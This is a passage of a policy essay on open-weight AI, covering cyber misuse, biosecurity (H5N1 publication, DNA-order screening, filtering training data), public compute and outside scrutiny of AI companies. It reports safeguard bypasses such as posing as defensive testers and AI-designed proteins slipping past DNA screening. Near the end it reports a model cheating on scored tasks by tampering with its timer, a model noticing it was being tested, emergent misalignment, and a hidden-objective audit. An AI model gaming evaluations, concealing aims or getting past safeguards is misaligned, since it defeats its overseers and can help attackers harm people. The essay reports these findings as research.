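But the incident does not show that open weights help defenders on balance. Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to run a large model, which few hospitals have, and its business depends on open models. Commercial models without the filters might have done the analysis as well if OpenAI had granted access a week earlier. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because its safeguards were loose, and CAISI found that they also allow help with developing attacks. Since OpenAI's closed models carried out the break-in, the incident also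 does not show how much damage attackers do with open ones.

Commentators disagreed about what to change. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, thought developers should keep their safeguards and give different users different levels of access. Developers have reason to be cautious. In recent attacks, criminals told models that they were doing legitimate defensive work, so a company that unblocked everyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in would also unblock such criminals.

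### Misuse of closed and open models

Anthropic's best-known case of misuse is an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. According to the company, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers did not need to download any weights, and they got past Claude's safeguards partly by presenting the work as defensive testing.

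Other criminals have used closed models. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites three reports from 2026. Google described criminals preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw, and was highly confident that AI had helped them exploit it. Anthropic recorded growing use of its models to write malicious software and steal passwords and data. OpenAI shut down a scam network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for investment fraud, romance fraud and impersonating the police.

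RUSI says most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. This weakens the case that keeping weights secret protects people. The four to seven months in the illustration may also shrink to zero if an attacker can trick a closed model into helping.

Documented cases are a poor guide to how much misuse involves open models, though. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can find misuse on their own servers, but misuse of a downloaded model is discovered only if the criminal advertises it or investigators obtain the machine. In 2023, for example, the email security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot reportedly built on the open model GPT-J, which criminals were advertising for sale to help write fraudulent emails. Even if open models accounted for half of all misuse, most published cases would probably still involve closed ones.

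Tests give a better idea of what open models would do for an attacker. AISI found that safeguards hardly got in the way of its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Kimi K3 helped develop and carry out attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder. These results show that the help is available, but not how many criminals use it or how much more it gives them than a closed model would. The NCSC expects that open-source and commercial models will together let a wider range of people carry out attacks.

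Police can also get less evidence when criminals misuse open-weight models, because any record of the prompts is likely to be on the criminals' own equipment. RUSI therefore wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to these models before serious criminals use them routinely.

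## Biology: where defenses take longer

A vaccine takes much longer to make than a software patch. In DARPA's contest, a patch took 45 minutes on average. A vaccine matched to a new strain of flu takes at least three to six months to reach people with the usual egg-based technology, according to *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017). Health workers then have to vaccinate people one at a time. Stockpiling a vaccine beforehand is a gamble, because nobody knows which strain will cause the next pandemic. Until a matched vaccine arrives, people depend on antiviral drugs, protective equipment and measures such as isolation.

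The delay is harmful because infections multiply. Suppose 100 people have a new virus and the number of infections doubles every week. After three months, about 820,000 people will have caught it. If a vaccine arrives four weeks sooner, one-sixteenth as many people will have caught the virus by then.

This makes biology the hardest case for openness. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers can use a published finding as soon as they understand it, while a defence may come months later or not at all. But biological attacks also take time, because they require a laboratory and practical skill as well as information. The risk of openness therefore depends largely on how much time published research, and now AI, saves attackers.

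### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each tried to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Each had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu passes between people. In nature H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, which showed that the virus might be able to evolve into a pandemic strain.

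The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general finding, as a warning, but leaving out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Its members explained in a statement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that they considered the possible harm unusually large. They compared their position with that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s, and knew that nobody in the life sciences had made such a recommendation before. The recommendation was not binding, but the government agreed with it and began looking for a secure way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

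In January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some from countries where the virus was circulating, to read both the full and the shortened papers under strict security. They preferred full publication because laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the details to recognise dangerous changes early, and the details might also help with vaccines.

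The Geneva group also thought that leaving out the details would not work. The methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. There was also no system for deciding who qualified to receive the details, sending them to laboratories in many countries and keeping them confidential. The group thought such a system might be useful one day but could not see how to build one quickly.

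The American board met again in March to consider revised papers and new evidence, and received a classified briefing. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' arguments. The majority concluded that nobody could use the revised papers to cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also feared that other countries would share less with the United States if it seemed to be withholding information useful to public health.

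The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could directly enable misuse. They expected the benefits to come slowly, since existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread. They also thought that looking for the changes made in the laboratory might distract people from different changes arising in nature. CTV News reported that one dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the meeting's agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration". Kawaoka told Scientific American that he believed the board had come to better understand the work's value for public health.

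In April, NIH director Francis Collins accepted the board's new advice, saying that the information had clear value and must reach those who could use it (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). But the Dutch government had been using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Both papers came out later that year.

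### What came of the research

The results were useful within a year. In 2013 H5N1 infected 26 people in Cambodia and killed 14. Adam and colleagues report that American investigators found some of the laboratory strain's changes in viruses from many of the patients. WHO coordinated work on a candidate vaccine, and the quick response may have brought it at least a month closer. It later turned out that the virus had not spread from person to person and that the changes had arisen in patients after they fell ill. The published research gave officials a reason to act early, but nobody can show that this prevented a pandemic.

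The findings may also not apply widely. When researchers made the same changes to a more recent strain, it did not spread between ferrets as the original had. That weakens the case for using the changes as a warning sign, though it presumably also makes the papers less useful to an attacker. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) adds that such experiments can explore only a few of the ways a virus might adapt, and that developers have made many vaccines without knowing in detail how the disease spreads.

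Adam and colleagues concluded that the promised benefits had yet to appear while the risks remained. They cite no case of anyone misusing the papers, but they note that experts often struggle to tell a deliberate or accidental outbreak from a natural one, so a lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

The dispute changed how the United States funds such research. Under a 2013 framework, the health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if they met seven conditions (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Scientists had to show, for example, that no safer method could answer the question and that the virus they wanted to make could plausibly arise in nature. They also had to expect to share the results widely. The government therefore made openness a condition of funding dangerous work, since research that nobody else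 can use has little benefit to weigh against the risk.

In 2014, after safety lapses at leading federal laboratories, the government stopped funding some research on flu and two other kinds of virus while it wrote new rules. A public funder can refuse a dangerous project or require precautions before it starts, but the rules, including the May 2024 version, do not cover privately funded research. A risky project therefore has more places to find money when there are many independent funders.

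### What AI adds for a beginner

AI models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by practice or by watching someone else. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical part. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

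For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no other human instruction. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. Because the comparison group had the internet, the trial came close to measuring marginal risk.

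| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups differed by one person in completing the core sequence, the main outcome. The AI group did better at growing cells, one of the three core tasks, and finished it about six days sooner. The difference in success at growing cells narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended regularly, though that was one of many comparisons.

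Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

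The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence.

Participants found AI less useful than one might expect from its test scores. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The AI group's confidence in its models fell during the study, while the other group increasingly believed that AI would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas a trained biologist can do both. If so, AI may help people with some training more than it helps beginners. The trial did not test people with some training,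 who are also closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

Other features of the trial probably made the tasks easier than they would be in a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not choose a more convenient one afterwards.

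The study's most serious limitation is the age of its models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. All of these are now well behind the frontier. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill at using AI are all still improving.

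O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that the developers of those models were less reassuring in 2025. Google wrote that versions of Gemini expected within months might reach the company's critical level for helping beginners do harm. Anthropic warned that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 significantly helping people with only basic scientific training. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

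These warnings are consistent with the trial. The companies said they could not rule out the possibility they warned about, and neither could the trial, because its estimate ranges up to 2.6. But both the warnings and the trial concern models from 2025, and the companies have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues want physical tests to continue as models change. Their trial was published six months after it ended, so a government that wants current evidence would probably have to fund a series of trials and see results before publication.

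### Screening DNA orders

Some defences in biology can be ready much faster than a vaccine. Making a protein designed on a computer requires physical DNA, and companies that sell custom DNA screen their orders for sequences linked to known dangers. AI design tools can produce a version of a dangerous protein that has an unfamiliar sequence but may still work like the original. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI could defeat the screening this way.

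A Microsoft-led team used open-source AI software to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands got through. The team then worked with the industry to update the screening systems. The updated systems caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

This was closer to fixing a software flaw than to developing a vaccine, because a small number of companies could install the repair before anyone else learned the details. The design tools were open to everyone, including people who might misuse them, but that openness also let the researchers find the weakness and test the repair.

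The remaining 3 percent is not the only limit. The variants existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins. The test also started from proteins already known to be dangerous, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting entirely new dangerous proteins a significant future challenge. Screening protects people only if DNA suppliers use it and keep it up to date. In a passage quoted by the DNA manufacturer IDT, the researchers ask governments to encourage good screening and to fund basic research on screening methods and regular tests of how well they work.

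### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Screening stops a dangerous design late, when somebody tries to order the DNA. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, tried to intervene earlier by building an open-weight model that had never learned the dangerous material and would therefore be harder to retrain for misuse.

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text on sensitive biology from the training data of some of them. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then reviewed some of these so that harmless ones could stay. The keyword filter removed about 8 percent of documents from the main stage of training. Screening the documents added less than 1 percent to the computing needed, so cost is unlikely to deter a developer.

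O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions on related but fairly harmless biology, to avoid working with dangerous information. The filtered models knew much less of this biology than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either.

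Filtering leaves a large gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no defense the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not much retraining. They think collecting good material may be harder for an attacker than the retraining itself, since the harmless substitute they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to create. Nobody yet knows how well that obstacle would stop attackers.

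The models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size, so filtering may work differently in frontier models. It seems to work better for removing precise facts than for preventing general tendencies such as abusive language. It can also keep useful knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a separate database of the missing material, but this option is only available while the model stays on the developer's servers, not once its weights are public.

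Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models and described a related method that had failed, so other groups can test and build on their work. They relied on donated chips for part of the research and on a British academic supercomputer to attack their own models. Without such support, an outside group could hardly have trained models from scratch to test filtering.

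### How much the researchers held back

Supporters of a broad research base can fairly cite both defenses as evidence for their view. The people who developed them came from a company, DNA suppliers, a nonprofit group and a government institute, none of which had all the expertise and access the work required.

Those who favour restriction can point out that all of these researchers took precautions when publishing. Wittmann and colleagues had the repairs in place before their paper appeared in October 2025, and they share the data through tiered access. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered text. For the trial with beginners, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication before authorising it.

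The restrictions hindered defense relatively little because most defenders could manage without the withheld material. A DNA supplier needs the updated software, not every sequence that once got past it, and another AI laboratory can use the filtering method without a collection of the removed documents. H5N1 was different because surveillance laboratories in many countries wanted the details themselves.

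In 2012 all 18 voting members of the American board, including the 6 who opposed Fouchier's paper, agreed on the need for a secure way to share such findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Tiered access to the screening data is a small version of such a system. Flu surveillance would need a much larger one, with rules that many governments accept and decisions made quickly enough to help during an outbreak.

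## Whether wider research limits the power of the leading companies

Research outside the leading AI companies can limit their power in two ways. Other organisations can use it to build rival systems, giving customers and governments an alternative. Outsiders can also use it to examine the leading companies' systems and tell the public what they find. Building a rival system takes an enormous amount of compute. Examining an existing one takes far less, so a research programme much too small to build a competitor can still scrutinise the leading companies' models well, although it may need the companies to grant access.

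### Public compute and private spending

The main American attempt to give outsiders compute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), one of the two programmes that Taufer and colleagues want the government to fund in full. Congress ordered a plan for it in 2020, and the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data, software and training. That money would come in three instalments of $750 million, because the task force expected equipment to last six years and wanted to add newer machines every two. Universities, nonprofit groups, start-ups and small businesses could apply to use the system. The task force wanted it to serve many modest projects and to let some users train very demanding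 models.

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital in 2026, roughly 1,700 times NAIRR's proposed annual budget. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of NAIRR's six-year budget about every 27 hours.

The comparison exaggerates the gap because most of the capital spending buys buildings and chips that serve paying customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The companies don't publish how much of their equipment they use for training models and running experiments, but even 1 percent of it would be worth about 17 times what the task force wanted to spend each year.

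NAIRR has also received much less than the task force proposed. It began as a pilot in January 2024. According to a University of Colorado summary, Congress gave it $30 million for fiscal 2026. That is 7 percent of the proposed annual average. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre. The centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. The award averages $7 million a year, whereas the task force estimated that running the programme would take $55 million to $65 million.

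The pilot has nevertheless reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, by Bruch's count, partly thanks to gifts. NSF lists more than 25 private-sector partners, and Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. One cloud company, Voltage Park, promised a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to NSF. That would keep 1,000 chips busy for about six weeks, which would greatly help a university department. But Meta reported using about 31 million H100 hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, so a gift of this size can support a lot of useful science without giving anyone the means to compete with Meta.

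Federal support for the wider field is uncertain. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists $965 million for AI in the agency's 2025 plan and $655 million in its request for 2027, a cut of about a third. Congress may well refuse, since for 2026 it gave NSF as a whole more than twice what the president had requested. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that a House panel has backed $7 billion for the agency for 2027, compared with a request of about $4 billion, though that would still be 20 percent less than the year before. The newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* reports that the administration also wants $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. If Congress approved both the supercomputers and the cut to NSF's AI funding, the government would own more computing power but pay fewer university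 researchers to study AI.

A laboratory doesn't always need the budget of a leading company to build a strong model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours and would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. A fully funded NAIRR could have paid for that many times over, but the figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and failed attempts, and DeepSeek already owned a large computing cluster. V3 also dates from 2024 and reached the frontier after other models had. Copying a known achievement usually costs less than making the next one, so public money on this scale could plausibly help laboratories build capable models after the leading companies do, but probably not overtake them.

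The leading companies' advantage also depends on their access to capital, which could shrink. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. A year earlier they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. Google's parent company plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to issue $95 billion. If investors lost patience, the companies might cut spending sharply. That would not necessarily help smaller competitors, which also need investors and have less income of their own.

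The newest company to spend on this scale, SpaceX, was already rich. It runs the Colossus data centers in Tennessee and planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. A fifth large company weakens the other four, since none of them can set terms alone, but research grants had little to do with SpaceX's entry.

### The structural critique

Some critics think the leading companies would stay in control even if open research had much more money. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make this case in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

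The critics base their argument on the difference between AI and ordinary software. Someone with a laptop and the code of a small program can run, study and change that program. A large AI model also needs data, human labour, development tools and compute, and publishing the weights supplies none of these. The critics accept that openness can bring some transparency and let people reuse and adapt a model, but they deny that it gives everybody a fair chance to compete.

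Compute is the clearest obstacle to competing with the leading companies. Anyone who wants to train a large model or offer one to many users has to buy scarce chips or rent them from a cloud company. Researchers have long used CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its chips, so switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Data is another obstacle, because the best collections are expensive to assemble and clean. A competitor must also hire many people, often at low pay, to label examples and rate its model's answers.

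Even the free tools can strengthen the companies that made them. The two best-known toolkits for building AI models are PyTorch, which Meta created, and TensorFlow, which Google created. Anyone may use them. Outsiders who use them produce work that fits easily into the companies' own systems, and students learn the companies' methods. The critics see a similar pattern in Google's earlier handling of Android, its phone system. Google gave away the code but kept control of the services that made Android phones attractive to buyers.

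Widder, Whittaker and West also object to how companies use the word "open" in politics. A company that releases weights can present itself as a defender of competition and ask for lighter rules, even though its licence restricts what others do and its data stays secret. In their view, a government that wants to spread power has to act on the market directly, for example through antitrust law, rather than rely on openness.

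Marciniak describes how a leading company's advantage grows. Better access to compute produces better models, which attract customers, and their payments finance the next generation of equipment. Customers who have adapted their data, security procedures and staff training to one supplier find it expensive to leave, even if a cheaper model appears.

A recent American project illustrates the dependence. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, is leading an effort to build fully open models for science, with data and code that anyone will be able to inspect. NSF says it is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The models could be among the most open capable ones anywhere, but the dominant chip supplier is paying for slightly more than half of the project. Nvidia has good reason to fund it because Nvidia gains when more laboratories train models, whichever laboratory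 succeeds, but that reason would not extend to research that made its chips unnecessary.

The critique is more convincing about infrastructure than about the control a user gains by downloading a model. A developer that sells access through its own servers can raise the price, change the model, refuse certain uses or close an account, but it can do none of these things to a customer who has the weights. Hugging Face, for example, did not need anyone's permission to use GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. It still depended on whoever made the chips, but a chip maker normally cannot read a customer's work or forbid particular questions after the sale. Open weights therefore reduce the leading companies' control over how people use models, while the owners of chips and data centers keep their control over computing power.

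### Rivals that anyone can download

How much open-weight models weaken the leading companies depends on how good those models are. Epoch AI, which compiles the list of notable models, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. For hacking, AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months. A business that wants to summarise documents or answer customers' questions can usually manage with a model as good as the best from four months ago, so the leading companies cannot charge much more for such work than it costs to run an open model. They keep their power over customers who need the best model available, such as a company racing to find security flaws before criminals do.

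Open-weight models are also spreading, but the strongest, such as GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, come from a few Chinese companies. Chinese models also lead American ones in downloads from Hugging Face. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times while a company may download it once and serve millions of people.

A hospital in Brazil benefits from being able to choose between AI suppliers from two rival countries. But this choice does less to address the worry that a small group might control advanced AI, because the alternative to a few American companies is a few Chinese ones, all subject to one government. That government could tell them to stop publishing, or they could stop on their own once they had enough paying customers.

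If every developer stopped releasing weights today, the models people have already downloaded would still work but would quickly fall behind. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held and the best open model started four months behind the leader, after a year it would manage tasks about a tenth as long as the leader's. Competition from open models therefore depends on somebody continuing to pay for new ones and give them away. Public funding could help, because a university or nonprofit laboratory has less reason to stop releasing its models when they become valuable.

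### Combining many small models

Instead of competing on size, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Monoliths* using thousands of existing specialised models together. In their design, a "router" sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well. Separate "judges" test the models beforehand for accuracy, bias, legality and other qualities that users care about. A small group that built an excellent model for contract law could then find users without building a general chatbot or a famous brand.

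One argument is that large general models have beaten specialised ones partly because people like asking everything in one place. High training costs keep most organisations from building a general model, and the single chat window keeps makers of specialised models from reaching customers. Specialised models are easier to test because there are fewer kinds of question to cover, and fixing one doesn't affect the others.

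Whether this works depends on the router. Take some invented numbers. A general model answers 80 percent of questions correctly. A specialist gets 90 percent right in its own field but only 50 percent elsewhere. If the router finds the right specialist for a share r of the questions, the combined system's accuracy is:

0.9r + 0.5(1 − r)

The system beats the general model only if its router is right more than 75 percent of the time. At 70 percent, users would do better to ask the general model everything. Mixed systems can avoid some of these losses by sending doubtful questions to the general model, but then they depend on its maker again. The leading companies' general models have also improved since 2025, so a specialist model now has to be better to be worth consulting.

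Most of the people behind the proposal work at Martian, which develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in it. The proposal also wouldn't disperse power completely, because the owner of a popular router would decide which developers got customers, much as search engine companies decide which websites get visitors. But the judges could be useful regardless of the number of developers, because they separate testing a model from selling it.

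### What outsiders have found without permission

Outside researchers can scrutinize the leading companies without outcompeting them. Some of the most informative work of recent years used only what the companies sold or published.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR paid 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since, and the trial provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code. But it revealed an error that customer surveys would have missed, and METR could run it without any company's approval because anyone could buy the tools.

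*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Companies advertise their rank on it. The researchers tracked which unnamed models appeared on the site and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can publish the score of the luckiest one. If 27 equally good models each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average overstate its model's quality by about 20 points. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta's, and others at universities including Princeton and Stanford. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

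In *Emergent Misalignment*, a third group, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), used OpenAI's commercial retraining service to teach GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The training examples contained only code, yet the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to a selected set of questions on other subjects. This probably surprised the developers too. The researchers found a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight model, which let other laboratories investigate it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI then looked for a cause in GPT-4o's internal workings, which it could examine more deeply than outsiders could, and published what it found.

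This kind of independence is limited because companies' terms of service often forbid what testers have to do, such as trying to get past safeguards. A company cannot easily suppress a finished paper, but it can hinder later research by closing the accounts researchers need. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that researchers could lose their accounts or face legal action for work done in good faith. They asked companies to promise not to punish such work if researchers follow agreed rules for reporting flaws.

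Open weights remove that risk. AISI could test GLM-5.2 for as long as it liked without depending on the model's developer. Outsiders can also retrain an open-weight model, study its internals and publish the exact procedure for others to repeat. But the models that outsiders can examine most freely are mostly not the leading companies' best ones.

### What companies let invited evaluators do

An evaluator usually needs an invitation to study the strongest models before release or with their safeguards off. For METR's report on GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI gave METR early access, let it read the model's written reasoning and answered confidential questions about how it had trained the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through the routes it had examined, such as speeding up AI research or escaping control. METR also found, from reasoning that a customer could not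 have seen, that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and once correctly identified METR as the tester.

In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this and said its other published reports had not needed such approval. There is no evidence that OpenAI removed anything important, but readers largely have to trust that it didn't.

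Evaluators who look beyond a model's score can find cheating that might otherwise be mistaken for skill. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for instance by interfering with the program that timed its work. On a larger set of mainly software tasks, it cheated in under 1 percent of attempts. On the research tasks, the model could see how METR would score it, which probably explains much of the difference.

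Government institutes get some of the deepest access to company systems. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI, the American institute, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Together they let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The public learned of this work from OpenAI, after the company had fixed the flaws and could present the episode as a success.

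AISI also publishes its own findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said that its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested, though doing so now took more effort. Between two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a general method of bypassing the safeguards on biological requests rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The report mostly gave overall trends from more than 30 models and did not grade each developer, so readers could not tell which companies had the weakest safeguards.

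If companies can block reports, the published ones may give a false picture even if each one is accurate. Suppose evaluators examine 20 models and find serious problems in 10. If the developers block half of the unfavourable reports, the public sees 10 favourable reports and 5 unfavourable ones. Two-thirds of the published reports are then favourable, although only half of the models tested had no serious problems. The bias would shrink if evaluators announced every examination when it began, because outsiders would notice a missing result.

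In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams and one artificial case cannot establish a general rule, and better methods may help outsiders who lack such access. Still, the result suggests that the faults testers are most likely to miss without the company's cooperation include some of the most worrying ones.

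Public compute could do a lot to help outside researchers scrutinise AI companies, at modest cost. The NAIRR Task Force listed auditing and testing among the work it hoped to support, and Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing capacity to check claims without depending on the firms they evaluate. The present NAIRR only partly meets that condition. It gives researchers free use of OpenAI's models, which they can test, but OpenAI is one of the programme's donors. Machines that the government bought or rented itself would be safer for this purpose, but the government can also withdraw its support. Government Executive reports that when NSF began cancelling grants in April 2025, it ended some for research on detecting deepfakes.

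A published finding also limits a company's power only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had an obvious reason to repair its agent quickly, since customers would not want a tool that strangers could take over. It would have had less reason to fix a fault that harmed only people who weren't its customers. Quirke and colleagues think competition gives companies an incentive to test and report too little so that they can release models sooner. In such cases, outside researchers can provide evidence, but a court, a regulator or a large buyer has to press the company to act on it.

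### Are fewer developers safer?

This assumes that more independent groups are desirable, but some people concerned about AI would prefer only a few developers to have the most advanced systems. If a country has 60 people qualified to examine frontier models, it can assign 12 to each of 5 developers but only 2 to each of 30. Five companies can also agree on a precaution more easily than thirty, and a government can watch a handful of huge data centers more easily than hundreds of small ones.

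Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give a version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI chips to the material for nuclear weapons, and argue that governments should track each chip, keep chips away from terrorists and hostile regimes, and protect the weights of powerful models from theft.

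However, they do not want a single winner. They warn that if the United States tried to build a superintelligent AI in a secret crash programme, China would probably notice and might sabotage it. They expect this threat to restrain the great powers, as fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. Their proposal would limit who can have the most dangerous systems and rely on rivalry between the states that have them. It works better when projects are few and visible, because a state has to notice a rival's project before it can threaten it. It does not protect citizens from their own government or its chosen companies.

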